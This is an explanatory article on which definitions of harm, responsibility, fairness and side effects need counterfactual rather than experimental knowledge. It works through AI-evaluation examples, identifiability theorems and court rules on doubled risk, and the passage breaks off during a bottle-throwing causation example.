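# Which definitions of harm, responsibility, fairness, manipulation and side effects need counterfactual knowledge

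## Three kinds of causal question and the data that answer them

Causal inference is the field of statistics and computer science that studies the effects of actions, such as the effect of a drug on patients, a price rise on sales, or an AI system on its users. Some of its questions concern whole populations, and a good experiment can settle them. Others concern a single case and an alternative that never took place, such as whether a patient who took a drug and died would have lived without it.

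Many of the terms that researchers and regulators apply to AI systems seem to have this second form. When we say that a system harmed or manipulated someone, or is responsible for her loss, we are usually comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise. Researchers have written formal definitions of these terms, and of fairness and side effects, that require different kinds of knowledge to apply. The averages from a trial are enough to apply some of these definitions, but even a perfect trial is not enough for others.

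The mathematics behind that difference is short, and an invented example explains most of it. Suppose a company offers an AI assistant that helps people study for an exam. Some people use it and some do not, and some pass while others fail.

### Two equations and four kinds of user

Researchers write such a situation down as a structural causal model: a set of equations that gives each variable as a function of its causes and of background noise, with a probability distribution over the noise. Let A be 1 for a person who has the assistant and 0 for a person who does not. Let Y be 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Two equations are enough:

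A ← f(U)

Y ← g(A, W)

The noise terms U and W stand for everything about a person that the equations leave out, such as her diligence, her free time and how well she slept. They may be correlated, since diligent people may be both quicker to sign up and more likely to pass. All the randomness is in these terms. In the general definition in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020), a value of the noise often represents one member of the population, such as a patient or a customer, and the equations determine everything else from that value.

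An intervention, written do(A = 1), sets a variable from outside. It replaces the first equation with A ← 1 and leaves the second equation and the noise unchanged. The value of Y that solves the altered equations for a given person is her potential outcome Y(1), the result she would get with the assistant. Her other potential outcome, Y(0), comes from do(A = 0) in the same way. An observer can see only the one that matches her actual situation, never both. In *Causal Inference*, Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025) call this the fundamental problem of causal inference, a name they take from the statistician Paul Holland. They also point out that the notation assumes the treatment comes in a single version and one person's outcome does not depend on whether other people receive it. An exam graded on a curve would violate the second condition.

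With two actions and two outcomes, there are only four types of people, however complicated the noise. Some would pass with or without the assistant, and some would fail either way. The "helped" would pass only with the assistant, and the "hurt" would pass only without it. "Hurt" here refers only to that pattern of results.

### Seeing, doing and imagining

In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, the computer scientist Judea Pearl (2018) sorts causal questions into three levels, which correspond to seeing, doing and imagining. The following examples apply these levels to the study assistant.

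| Level | A question about the assistant | In symbols | Data that settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observational | Of the people who chose the assistant, how many passed? | P(Y = 1 given A = 1) | Usage logs and exam results |
| Interventional | How many would pass if everyone had it? | P(Y = 1 given do(A = 1)) | A randomised trial |
| Counterfactual | Dana had it and failed. Would she have passed without it? | P(Y(0) = 1 given A = 1, Y = 0) | In general, neither |

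The top two rows differ as correlation differs from causation, and the difference can be large enough to reverse a conclusion. Bareinboim and colleagues describe a hypothetical drug that helps patients with a natural resistance to a disease and makes everyone else worse. Doctors prescribe it mainly to patients with a certain symptom, which only resistant patients show. The drug therefore looks effective in the records, where 74% of patients who take it survive, against 32% of those who do not. But if everyone took it, only 25% would survive, and if no one did, 40% would.

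The difference between the bottom two rows, interventional and counterfactual questions, is less familiar. Wang and colleagues illustrate it with an example from a 2017 textbook. Someone offers you $10,000 for calling a coin toss correctly, and you call heads and lose. In an experiment with thousands of players, half would win whichever side they called, so the interventional effect of calling heads rather than tails is zero. But on this toss the coin landed tails, so you would have won the $10,000 if you had called tails.

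That last answer comes from knowing the mechanism. A player who loses after calling heads can tell that the coin fell tails, and can then work out what a different call would have produced with the same coin fall. Someone who saw only a long list of calls and winnings, without knowing how the game worked, could not do this, because the list would look the same if the call had no effect on whether each player won. For patients and students, the mechanism is mostly unknown. Repetition doesn't solve the problem either because, as Pearl points out, experimenters cannot take the subjects who received a drug and rerun the experiment on them without it.

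With a complete structural causal model, all three kinds of question can be answered by adding up the probabilities of the noise values under which the event in question occurs. For an observational quantity, the original equations determine whether the event occurs. For an interventional quantity, the equations as altered by one intervention do. A counterfactual quantity such as P(Y(1) = 0, Y(0) = 1), the share of people hurt, requires two altered sets of equations, solved for the same noise. However, evaluators rarely have the complete model and usually have only data that it generated.

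### One trial, two populations

Suppose the company now runs an ideal trial. It assigns the assistant to people at random, everyone complies, nobody drops out, and the sample is very large. The pass rate is 70% with the assistant and 60% without it. Here are two populations that could produce these results.

| Kind of user | Without the assistant | With the assistant | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
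| Passes either way | pass | pass | 60% | 30% |
| Helped | fail | pass | 10% | 40% |
| Hurt | pass | fail | 0% | 30% |
| Fails either way | fail | fail | 30% | 0% |

The people who pass with the assistant are those who pass either way plus those it helps, which is 60% + 10% = 70% in model A and 30% + 40% = 70% in model B. The people who pass without it are those who pass either way plus those it would have hurt, which is 60% + 0% = 60% in model A and 30% + 30% = 60% in model B. The trial results are therefore the same under both models, even though the assistant hurts nobody in model A and hurts 30% of potential users in model B.

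The average effect is the share of people helped minus the share hurt, so it is a gain of ten points in both cases (10 − 0 and 40 − 30). *A Model of a Randomized Experiment* (2019) applies the same subtraction to PROWESS, a clinical trial of a sepsis drug in 1,690 patients. The difference in death rates between the two arms is the fraction of patients the drug would kill minus the fraction it would save, so a drug that lowers overall mortality may still kill some patients.

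A larger trial would not help distinguish the two models. It would estimate the 70% and 60% figures more precisely, but both models already agree on those. Any set of results, from a trial of any size, is exactly as probable under model A as under model B, so an evaluator who thought the models equally likely before the trial should still think so afterwards.

If Dana was in the trial, had the assistant and failed, the two models also imply opposite conclusions about her. Under model A, she belongs to the 30% who fail with or without the assistant, so it made no difference to her result. Under model B, nobody fails both with and without the assistant, so she would have passed without it.

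The models differ in the joint distribution of potential outcomes, which is how often each combination, such as "pass without, fail with", occurs in the population. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (Wu and Wang, 2026) describes the limit of randomisation in terms of marginal distributions, meaning the distribution of each potential outcome taken on its own. A randomised trial determines the distributions of Y(1) and Y(0), but it does not determine how the two outcomes are combined in the same person.

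Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the available data and the stated assumptions fix it to a single value. In *What's the Harm?*, Kallus (2022) makes this precise by supposing infinite data, which removes sampling error. A quantity is then identifiable if it has the same value in every population that would generate exactly those data. In the exam trial, the average effect is identifiable because it is ten points in every compatible population. The share of people hurt is not identifiable, since it can take any value from 0% to 30% across compatible populations.

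Kallus had in mind A/B tests, the trials that online companies run on their users. If half the users shown version A click and half the users shown version B click, switching from A to B may affect nobody, or it may make half of all users start clicking and the other half stop.

Whether a quantity is identifiable depends on the stated assumptions as well as the data. Suppose the company assumes that its assistant never turns a pass into a fail. Then model A is the only population left, and the share hurt is identifiable as zero, but this zero comes from the assumption rather than from anything the trial established.

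### The causal hierarchy theorem and its exceptions

Pairs like models A and B are normal. Bareinboim and colleagues' causal hierarchy theorem shows that, except in special models, the facts at one level do not fix all the facts at the levels above. For almost every structural causal model, there is another that matches it in every observation and every possible experiment but differs from it on some counterfactual. Answering questions at a given level therefore requires knowledge from that level or higher.

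The proof changes the model very slightly in a way that no experiment can detect. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) uses a small construction that carries over to the exam trial. In model A, it would change two people in every hundred. One who passed either way now passes only without the assistant, and one who failed either way now passes only with it. As a result, 59% pass either way, 11% are helped, 1% are hurt and 29% fail either way. The pass rates are still 59% + 11% = 70% with the assistant and 59% + 1% = 60% without it.

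So a trial of unlimited size could not confirm that the assistant hurts nobody. Ibeling and Icard prove more generally that experiments cannot confirm any assumption strong enough to justify arbitrary counterfactual inferences from experimental data, even for a researcher who sees a new sample from every conceivable experiment at every step. An evaluator who reports a counterfactual quantity as a single number is nearly always relying on an assumption as well as the data, and readers are entitled to ask what it is.

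Observational data never settle every question about interventions, because for every model, another model matches all the observations but predicts a different result for some experiment. Experimental data nearly always leave some counterfactual questions open too, but for some models they settle all of them. These exceptions are rare in the technical sense that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution over models has zero probability of being one. But AI systems aren't drawn at random, and engineers build some of them to be exceptions.

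Experiments can sometimes settle counterfactual questions, most clearly when the outcome is deterministic. Bareinboim and colleagues describe a model in which a fair coin sets X, and Y copies X. Every experiment that sets X to 1 produces Y = 1, and every experiment that sets X to 0 produces Y = 0. No model in which some units respond differently fits these results, so the experiments settle the counterfactuals too. The same holds for a program that always returns the same output for the same input, but not for the person reading that output.

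A trial can reveal the share of people a treatment hurts if the outcome in one arm is certain. Kallus proves that this share is identifiable only if, within practically every group defined by the recorded characteristics, the outcome is certain either with the treatment or without it. He calls such cases degenerate, but they can occur in tests of AI systems. If no novice can complete a task unaided, then every novice who completes it with an assistant would have failed without it, so the success rate is also the share of novices who succeeded because of the assistant.

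The theorem also concerns each level as a whole, so it does not imply that every quantity at the third level is beyond the reach of experiments. Yang and Bareinboim, in *A Hierarchy of Graphical Models for Counterfactual Inferences*, discuss one that experimenters can sample, which is how people who would naturally follow one diet would fare on another. To do so, they record which diet each person was about to choose and then assign diets at random. But no randomised experiment can determine the share of people who would respond one way to the first diet and the opposite way to the second. The next section gives a rule for telling which quantities experiments can reach.

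The theorem concerns what data can establish without assumptions about the mechanism. The paper that proves it warns against reading it as a general impossibility result. Much of causal inference consists of finding modest assumptions that let data at one level answer questions at a higher one.

### Safety terms and trial averages

People who evaluate AI systems face this problem because their evidence doesn't match their vocabulary. The European Union's AI Act, as reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices*, prohibits certain manipulative techniques that cause people "to take a decision that they would not have otherwise taken" where significant harm results or is reasonably likely. Read literally, that wording raises the same kind of question as Dana's, but the evidence evaluators typically have is a pair of success rates.

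*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), for example, randomly assigned novices to work on laboratory tasks with either now-superseded large language models or the internet alone. The main outcome was whether they completed the core steps of viral reverse genetics, from cell culture to virus production. Of the 77 people with language models, 4 completed them (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 with the internet alone (6.6%).

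That result is uncertain for two separate reasons. One is sampling error, which is large (the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62) but would shrink in a bigger trial.

The other problem would remain however large the trial was. Suppose a vast trial confirmed success rates of exactly 5.2% with language models and 6.6% with the internet alone. Those averages would fit a case in which the models enabled nobody, 5.2% of novices would succeed either way, and another 1.4% would succeed only with the internet alone. They would also fit a case in which everyone who succeeded with the models would otherwise have failed, and the models caused the 6.6% who would have succeeded with the internet alone to fail.

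Whether that matters depends on the question. Wu and Wang caution that counterfactual quantities need not improve a decision when the marginal distributions already contain what the decision-maker wants to know. A regulator who cares only about how many novices would succeed if everyone had access can work from the two rates, even though the interval around them is wide. The two rates are not enough for an investigator who must say whether a particular novice succeeded because of the language model.

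## How to tell which level a definition needs

The wording of a definition is a poor guide to the evidence it needs. The average gain from the study assistant and the share of users it helps sound similar, but the trial determined the average gain, ten points, and only narrowed the share helped to between 10% and 40%. Wu and Wang propose writing the definition in terms of potential outcomes and checking what it uses. If it uses only the separate distribution of each potential outcome, it is interventional. If it also depends on how the outcomes combine in the same person, or on one particular individual's outcomes, it is counterfactual.

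The table applies the test to some of their examples. In the last row, S is a decision about a person, such as admission to a course, and 1 and 0 stand for two values of a protected attribute such as gender.

| Quantity | In potential outcomes | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Average effect | Mean of Y(1) − Y(0) | Separate distributions |
| Effect on the median | Median of Y(1) minus median of Y(0) | Separate distributions |
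| Share hurt | P(Y(0) = 1, Y(1) = 0) | Joint distribution |
| Persuasion rate | P(Y(1) = 1 given Y(0) = 0) | Joint distribution |
| Probability of necessity | P(Y(0) = 0 given A = 1, Y = 1) | Joint distribution |
| Effect on one person | Y(1) − Y(0) for that person | That person's outcomes |
| Counterfactual fairness | S(1) = S(0) for every person | Each person's outcomes |

A small change to a formula can change which level it needs. The effect on the median is the median score with the assistant minus the median score without it, and a trial can estimate both. But the median of the individual effects also needs the joint distribution of students' scores with and without the assistant. Suppose three students would score 50, 60 and 70 without the assistant, and the scores with it are also 50, 60 and 70. If each student keeps the same score, the median individual effect is zero. If the scores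 move from 50 to 60, from 60 to 70 and from 70 to 50, the median individual effect is a gain of ten points. The mean effect is zero in both cases.

A definition can also involve a potential outcome that is written as an observed one. The probability of necessity concerns both potential outcomes of the same person, Y(0) and Y(1), although only Y(0) is written explicitly. For someone who had the assistant (A = 1), the observed outcome Y is Y(1), so the formula is P(Y(0) = 0 given A = 1, Y(1) = 1). It helps to make this substitution before applying the test.

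The average effect among people with the same recorded characteristics does not give the effect on each of them. For example, the average effect among first-year students with part-time jobs still uses only separate distributions, now within that group. Wu and Wang imagine a group of ten people with an average effect of 0.1, in which five people gain 1 and five lose 0.8. A rule of treating every group with a positive average effect would harm half of this group. Someone who knew the joint distribution would know that half the group loses, but not whether a given person is in that half.

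### Sums pass and products fail

Checking a formula for signs of a joint distribution works well enough when the formula is short. Evaluators often want longer formulas, such as scores that reward good outcomes and penalise harm and unnecessary intervention. *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss* (Koch and Imai, 2026) gives an exact criterion for such scores.

A loss is a number that expresses how bad it is to take a certain action for a person with certain potential outcomes. An ordinary loss depends only on the action taken and the outcome that followed, while a counterfactual loss may also depend on what the other actions would have led to. An evaluator wants to know the expected loss of a policy, which is a rule that chooses actions based on people's recorded characteristics.

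Koch and Imai assume that, among people with the same recorded characteristics, past decisions were as good as random and every action had some chance of being chosen. An ideal randomised trial meets both conditions. They then prove that the expected loss of every policy is identifiable if and only if the loss can be written as a sum in which each term uses one potential outcome:

loss(d; y₀, y₁, …) = w₀(d, y₀) + w₁(d, y₁) + …

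Here d is the action taken, y₀ and y₁ are the values of Y(0) and Y(1), and w₀ and w₁ are functions that can take any form and may also depend on recorded characteristics.

One direction of the proof is easy because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, and each term here depends on the distribution of only one potential outcome, which the trial provides.

For the other direction, take two actions and two outcomes, and make the undetectable change that Ibeling and Icard use: move equal shares of people out of "passes either way" and "fails either way", and put half of them into "helped" and half into "hurt". (Moving 30 points out of each group turns model A into model B.) The expected loss stays the same only if, for each action,

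loss(fails either way) + loss(passes either way) = loss(helped) + loss(hurt).

The equality can be checked by hand. If its two sides differ, two populations can have identical trial results but different expected losses, so the expected loss is not identifiable from trials. Ang Li and Judea Pearl showed in 2019 that the equality is sufficient for identification, and Koch and Imai show that it is also necessary.

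| Expression | Fails either way + passes either way | Helped + hurt | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y(1) − Y(0) | 0 + 0 = 0 | 1 − 1 = 0 | Identifiable |
| Y(0)(1 − Y(1)), which is 1 for a person hurt | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 + 1 = 1 | Not identifiable |
| The larger of Y(0) and Y(1) | 0 + 1 = 1 | 1 + 1 = 2 | Not identifiable |
| Y(1) − Y(0) without its sign | 0 + 0 = 0 | 1 + 1 = 2 | Not identifiable |

The failures in the table are typical. A definition usually needs the joint distribution if it multiplies different potential outcomes, takes maxima or minima across actions, takes absolute differences person by person, or conditions on the outcome that occurred. The probability of necessity, for example, conditions on that outcome, and its numerator contains a product because it counts people for whom both Y(1) = 1 and Y(0) = 0.

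A formula that shows one of these warning signs may still not need counterfactual knowledge. For example, the indicator of being hurt minus the indicator of being helped is Y(0)(1 − Y(1)) − Y(1)(1 − Y(0)). When this is multiplied out, the products cancel and leave Y(0) − Y(1). For longer formulas, Koch and Imai turn the check into a set of linear equations that a computer can solve from the loss alone, without data. The computation grows exponentially with the number of actions.

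The theorem is also about whether a loss can be identified in every possible population, so a loss that fails may still be identifiable in a particular one. For example, if nobody in a population could succeed without help, the share of people hurt by the help must be zero.

### Choosing between actions takes less than measuring harm

Often the evaluator only needs to know which policy is better, and for this Koch and Imai relax the condition. The loss may include an extra term that combines the potential outcomes in any way, provided the term is the same whichever action is taken. This term makes the expected loss unidentifiable, but it cancels when two policies are compared. Differences in expected loss between policies are identifiable if and only if the loss has this form.

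In decision theory, regret is the best outcome any action would have produced minus the outcome of the action taken. Expected regret fails the stricter test because the best outcome is a maximum, but it passes the relaxed test because that maximum does not depend on which action was taken. In the exam trial, the expected regret of giving everyone the assistant is the share hurt, which is 0% in model A and 30% in model B. The expected regret of giving it to nobody is the share helped, which is 10% in model A and 40% in model B. In both models, expected regret is 10 percentage points lower if everyone gets the assistant. The company can therefore use the trial to choose the option with less expected regret, even though it cannot tell how much regret that option involves.

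The average effect is no longer enough once the evaluator counts harm more heavily than benefit. Koch and Imai discuss a loss that Imai had designed with Eli Ben-Michael and Zhichao Jiang to reflect the medical principle of doing no harm, under which killing a patient is worse than failing to save one. Suppose a regulator similarly counts each person the assistant hurts as twice as important as each person it helps. Under model A, the assistant hurts nobody and helps 10%, so the regulator should allow it. Under model B, the harm counts as 2 × 30 = 60 against a benefit of 40, so the regulator should not allow it, even though the trial results are the same. The comparison is identifiable only when the weights are equal, in which case it reduces to the average effect.

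Koch and Imai prove that with two actions, any identifiable counterfactual loss ranks policies the same way as some ordinary loss. Suppose the company wants to add a penalty whenever it gives the assistant to someone who would have passed without it. The penalty depends on Y(0) for people who have the assistant, which nobody observes. But for everyone who would pass unaided, the company can subtract the same penalty from both options without changing how policies rank. This leaves a credit for each person who passes after not receiving the assistant, which the company can observe.

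### Three choices at a bail hearing

This trick can fail when there are three or more actions, and counterfactual losses may then express something that ordinary losses cannot. In Koch and Imai's example, a judge can release an arrested person outright, release them under supervision, or detain them until trial. The good outcome is that the person commits no new crime, and the example assumes that detention always achieves this.

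In an illustrative example, the losses are 1 for a crime, 0.03 for supervision and 0.30 for detention. Of the people arrested, 20% would commit no crime under any option, 25% would commit one only if released outright, 20% would commit one only if supervised, and 35% would commit one unless detained. So 40% would commit no crime if released outright, and 45% would commit none if supervised.

Under an ordinary loss function, the expected loss per person is 0.60 for release (60% would commit a crime), 0.55 + 0.03 = 0.58 for supervision, and 0.30 for detention, so the judge should detain everyone.

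We can also penalize unnecessary harshness. Detention incurs a penalty of r for each milder option under which no crime would have occurred, and supervision incurs r/10 if no crime would have occurred under release. The expected costs become 0.60 for release, 0.58 + 0.04r for supervision and 0.30 + 0.85r for detention.

| Penalty r | Release | Supervision | Detention | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
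| 0 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.30 | Detention |
| 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.596 | 0.64 | Supervision |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 1.15 | Release |

Every number in the table comes from the two separate rates, 40% and 45%, even though the penalty refers to outcomes that never happened. The loss is a sum of terms that each use one potential outcome, so it can be determined from data in which decisions were as good as random.

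No ordinary loss ranks the options this way for every population. Detention incurs a penalty for people who would have been safe to release, and removing that penalty without changing the ranking means subtracting it from all three options. With only two options, the subtraction leaves a credit on the outcome of the option actually chosen. With three, supervision also gets a term that depends on what outright release would have led to, which an ordinary loss cannot contain. Koch and Imai describe what the counterfactual loss adds as the difficulty of a decision, since preventing a crime counts for more if few of the alternatives would have prevented it.

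The judge may also want to penalise harm to the public, for example when someone released outright commits a crime that supervision would have prevented. That penalty applies when Y(0) = 0 and Y(1) = 1, so the loss includes the product (1 − Y(0))Y(1) and its expected value is no longer identifiable. In the example, 25% of people fit this description, but the rates of 40% and 45% are compatible with any share from 5% to 45%.

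An assumption can remove the need for counterfactual knowledge. Koch and Imai prove that every counterfactual loss becomes additive if the outcome is binary and a harsher option never does worse than a milder one for anybody. The second condition, called monotonicity, rules out people who would commit a crime only under supervision, so (1 − Y(0))Y(1) simplifies to Y(1) − Y(0), and its expected value is 45% − 40% = 5%.

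In this population, however, the monotonicity assumption is false, because 20% of people would commit a crime only under supervision. A judge who relied on it would estimate that supervision could have prevented a crime in 5% of arrests, when the true figure is 25%. The judge could not detect the error from the data, because a rise in the success rate from 40% to 45% is consistent with monotonicity. Data can refute the assumption if the success rate falls as the options get harsher, but they cannot confirm it. The result is also specific to binary outcomes. Wu and Wang note that monotonicity generally does not determine the joint distribution when outcomes are graded or continuous, such as exam scores.

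### The disputed case of the effect on the treated

Researchers classify the effect of treatment on the treated, a common quantity, in different ways. It is the average of Y(1) − Y(0) among people with A = 1. *Effects of Treatment on the Treated* (Shpitser and Pearl, 2012) gives the example of a policymaker who is thinking of closing a job-training programme and wants to know how much its graduates would have earned without it. The policymaker needs the average among those who enrolled rather than the average for the whole population, because people who enrol have particular needs and qualities.

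Pearl gives each level of his hierarchy a "syntactic signature", the form its expressions take. An interventional expression describes a single imagined world. The effect of a training programme on the treated includes what people who enrolled would have earned without it, so it combines an imagined world without training with the actual one, in which they enrolled. Shpitser and Pearl call this effect counterfactual for that reason, and Park and Lee (2026) follow their convention in *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making*. Wu and Wang call it interventional because it compares the distributions, among the treated, of earnings with training, Y(1), and without it, Y(0), and doesn't depend on how the two combine in one person. Wang and colleagues also list it with the interventional quantities.

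Wu and Wang say that people can choose different labels for a quantity without disagreeing about whether data identify it. How a quantity is written, which distribution it needs and whether the available data identify it are separate questions, as the effect on the treated shows.

The same quantity can be written as a counterfactual expression or an interventional one. Shpitser and Pearl prove that one can add a variable W to the model, with the same causes as the treatment and no effects. W records what each person would have chosen. The counterfactual expression then becomes an interventional one, the distribution of Y given W under do(A = 0). They also point out that raising every patient's current dose by a fixed amount leads to the same kind of counterfactual expression. Yet a clinic could try that policy and see what happened.

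*Multiteam semantics for interventionist counterfactuals* (2023) reports that the philosopher Tim Maudlin objects to Pearl's dividing line altogether, arguing that the definition of an intervention already involves counterfactual reasoning. Models A and B are enough to establish the line between separate and joint distributions, and his criticism does not affect it.

Whether data identify the effect on the treated depends on what was recorded. In a trial that assigns treatment at random, the average effect on the people assigned to it is the same as the average effect on everyone. But if "the treated" means the people who would have chosen the treatment, a trial that overrides their choices without recording them is not enough by itself to identify the effect.

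Usage logs, combined with the trial, can sometimes reveal the effect on the students who choose the study assistant. Suppose half of all students would choose it. The trial shows that 60% of all students would pass without it, and the logs show that 50% of those who decline it pass. So 70% of those who choose it would have passed without it, because the average of 50% and 70% is 60%. If the logs show that 76% of them pass with it, its effect on them is six percentage points, compared with ten for students in general.

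With three or more options, this subtraction generally leaves too many unknowns, because the people who did not choose a given option fall into several groups. Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2014) warn in *Causal Inference with a Graphical Hierarchy of Interventions* that effects on the treated may not be identified even when the investigator controls the treatment.

Without a trial, the answer depends on the assumptions. If recorded characteristics account for everything that affects both the choice and the outcome, evaluators can estimate how users would have fared as non-users. They take the results of non-users with each set of characteristics and weight them by how common those characteristics are among users. *What Makes Treatment Effects Identifiable?* (2025) studies a broader class of observational data in which the same condition determines whether the average effect and the effect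 on the treated are identifiable. This does not hold under all assumptions. Shpitser and Pearl give causal diagrams in which the data identify the effect of setting everyone's treatment to a given value, but not the effect of that value on people who actually received another.

The trial and the logs together show that 30% of the students who choose the assistant would fail without it. The probability of necessity is that share among only those who chose it and passed. The two quantities look almost the same in Pearl's notation, but the probability of necessity depends on how often the same student would pass with the assistant and fail without it. The trial and logs don't show this, so the probability of necessity could be anywhere from about 8% to 39%.

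## Responsibility for an outcome that has already happened

Suppose a lender tests an AI system that advises borrowers on their debts. In a very large randomised trial, 30% of borrowers with the system default within a year, compared with 20% of those without it. Ruth, a participant who had the system, defaults and sues the lender, arguing that the system caused her default.

The standard legal starting point is the but-for test, under which an event caused an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. *The Probability of Causation* (Dawid, Musio and Murtas, 2017) explains why trial results help less with Ruth's question than with that of a borrower who is still deciding. That borrower can compare a 30% risk with a 20% risk and choose. In Ruth's case, we already know that she had the system and defaulted, but not whether the system led to the default.

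### The probability that the system made the difference

Let A = 1 mean that a borrower has the system and Y = 1 that she defaults, so that 1 is now the bad outcome. The probability of necessity, which Wu and Wang describe as a probabilistic version of the but-for principle, is

P(Y(0) = 0 given A = 1, Y = 1) = P(Y(1) = 1, Y(0) = 0) / P(Y(1) = 1).

The two sides are equal when the system is assigned at random, as in the trial. The denominator is the 30% default rate. The numerator is the share of borrowers who would default with the system and repay without it. This share, like the share of students hurt by the study assistant, depends on the joint distribution. Here are the two most extreme populations that fit the results.

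| Kind of borrower | Without the system | With the system | Fewest defaults caused | Most defaults caused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defaults either way | default | default | 20% | 0% |
| Ruined by the system | repay | default | 10% | 30% |
| Rescued by the system | default | repay | 0% | 20% |
| Repays either way | repay | repay | 70% | 50% |

In the first population, 10 of every 30 defaults among people who had the system would not have happened without it, so the probability of necessity is 1/3. In the second, none of the defaults among people who had the system would have happened without it, so the probability is 1. The probability cannot be below 1/3 because only 20% of borrowers would default without the system, so they can account for at most 20 of the 30 percentage points.

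Civil courts ask whether causation is more likely than not, a standard that *Causality and Association* (2007) also calls the "51% rule". The range from 1/3 to 1 includes values above and below one half, so the trial's results do not settle Ruth's case.

A stronger effect could decide it, because the lower limit on the probability of necessity is 1 − 1/RR, where RR is the risk with the system divided by the risk without it (here 0.30/0.20 = 1.5). If the system more than doubles the risk, fewer than half of the defaults among people with the system would have happened anyway, so the probability of necessity is above one half. In an example from Dawid and colleagues, 30% of people with headaches recover with aspirin and 12% without it. The ratio is 2.5, so if someone took aspirin and recovered, the probability that they would not have recovered without it is at least 60%.

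Even when the ratio is below two, the system may still be more likely than not to have caused Ruth's default. If it rescues a share s of borrowers, it must ruin a share of 10% + s to produce the ten-point rise in defaults. Ruth's probability of necessity is then (10% + s)/30%, which rises with s and exceeds one half once s exceeds 5%.

If the system rescues nobody, the probability is exactly 1/3. The assumption that it rescues nobody is called monotonicity, and it is one of the assumptions under which the bounds can collapse to a single value (Tian and Pearl, 2013, *Probabilities of Causation*). A lender that cites the low ratio in its defence is therefore assuming that its product rescued few people or none.

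Ruth's risk without the system is harder to estimate if she chose to use it herself. She may have turned to it because she was already in trouble, in which case her risk without it would have been above 20%. *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (2013) therefore requires a sound trial, a person comparable with its participants, and an analyst who knows enough about her that her choice would tell them nothing more about how she would fare.

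Usage logs can help when that second condition fails. Tian and Pearl's bounds combine a trial with records of people who made their own choices, as in the study-assistant example. Occasionally the combination settles the question. Suppose half of all borrowers decline the system when they have the choice, and 40% of those who decline it default. These defaulters are 20% of all borrowers. But according to the trial, only 20% of all borrowers would default without the system, so nobody who chose the system would have defaulted without it. The system therefore caused every default among its users.

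The phrase "without the system" also needs a definition. Ruth might have had no advice, a human adviser or a rival company's chatbot, and Y(0) could differ across these cases. This choice of default action can be a matter of policy. When public authorities sued tobacco companies over the health costs of smoking, the companies could argue that smokers die earlier and so cost less. *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* reports that courts have usually refused to admit this defence. They instead compare the real world with an imagined one in which people live exactly as long as they really did, but in better health because they smoked less.

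### The doubled-risk rule in court

Some American courts have required plaintiffs to show a doubled risk. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, 43 F.3d 1311 (1995), a federal appeals court considered claims that the drug Bendectin, taken during pregnancy, had caused limb defects in children. About one child in a thousand is born with such a defect even without the drug. The court held that California law required evidence that the rate was above two per thousand among children whose mothers took the drug. The families' experts did not offer any, and the families lost.

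The court went further and wrote that a ratio below two "actually tends to disprove legal causation". This follows arithmetically only if the drug prevented few or no defects. That may be a fair assumption about Bendectin and limb defects, but it is much less natural for a system that gives advice, because the same advice can harm one borrower and help another.

In its footnotes, the court acknowledged that the rule would produce some unjust results. Some people injured by a drug would recover nothing, although a looser rule would compensate many people the drug had not injured. The court also allowed a plaintiff to combine a ratio below two with other evidence. In its example of a smoker who does not drink, the ratio might be 1.5 for smokers in general but above two in a comparison restricted to non-drinkers. Ruth could similarly restrict the comparison to borrowers with irregular incomes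 like hers. If they default at a rate of 40% with the system and 15% without it, her probability of necessity is at least 1 − 15/40 = 62.5%.

The rule can also help plaintiffs. Schachtman Law, a legal blog, quotes a later court's opinion in *Cooper*, about the drug Actos and bladder cancer. The studies in that case gave hazard ratios from 2.54 to 6.97, and the court reasoned that a ratio above two makes such studies admissible as evidence that the drug probably caused a particular person's disease. If we treat these as risk ratios, the probability of necessity is at least 61% for the lowest ratio and at least 86% for the highest.

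These calculations treat the ratio as known, but a court has only an estimate. *Causality and Association* mentions a stricter proposal that would require the lower end of the 95% confidence interval to be above two.

A separate dispute concerns exposures that make an outcome happen sooner. *Reference Guide on Epidemiology* (Green, Freedman and Gordis, 2011), a chapter in a manual on scientific evidence, distinguishes general causation (whether an agent can cause a disease) from specific causation (whether it did so in a particular person), and says that epidemiology focuses on the first. According to Schachtman Law's *ALI Reporters Are Snookered by Racette Fallacy* (2015), the chapter also warns against relying on a doubled risk when an exposure brings a disease forward. Suppose the lender's system made people default in March who would otherwise have defaulted in November. The default rate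 for the whole year would be the same with and without the system. The blog post argues that researchers can calculate the risk ratio over shorter periods. That would reveal the effect here, provided the court is asking about a default in March rather than a default at any time that year.

### When a second cause was waiting

The but-for test sometimes gives the wrong answer even when every fact is known. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Billy's aim was perfect, so the bottle would have shattered even without Suzy's throw. Her throw therefore fails the but-for test, yet most people would say her throw broke the bottle.

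AI systems could produce the same pattern. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) describes a hypothetical military drone that bombs a refugee camp when a rebel group was about to kill everyone in it. The drone killed the refugees even though they would have died without the bombing.

Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed many definitions of an actual cause to deal with such cases. One of the most widely used is named after Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, gives the simplest of its three versions. An event X = x is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

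1. X = x and the outcome both happened.
2. There is a set of other variables, possibly empty, such that if we hold them at the values they actually had and change X, the outcome no longer happens.
3. X = x contains nothing superfluous. (Without this condition, "Suzy threw and sneezed" would count as a cause.)

If the set in the second condition is empty, the condition is the but-for test. To apply the definition to the bottle, Halpern uses separate variables for throwing and hitting:

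Suzy hits ← Suzy throws

Billy hits ← Billy throws and Suzy does not hit

Bottle shatters ← Suzy hits or Billy hits

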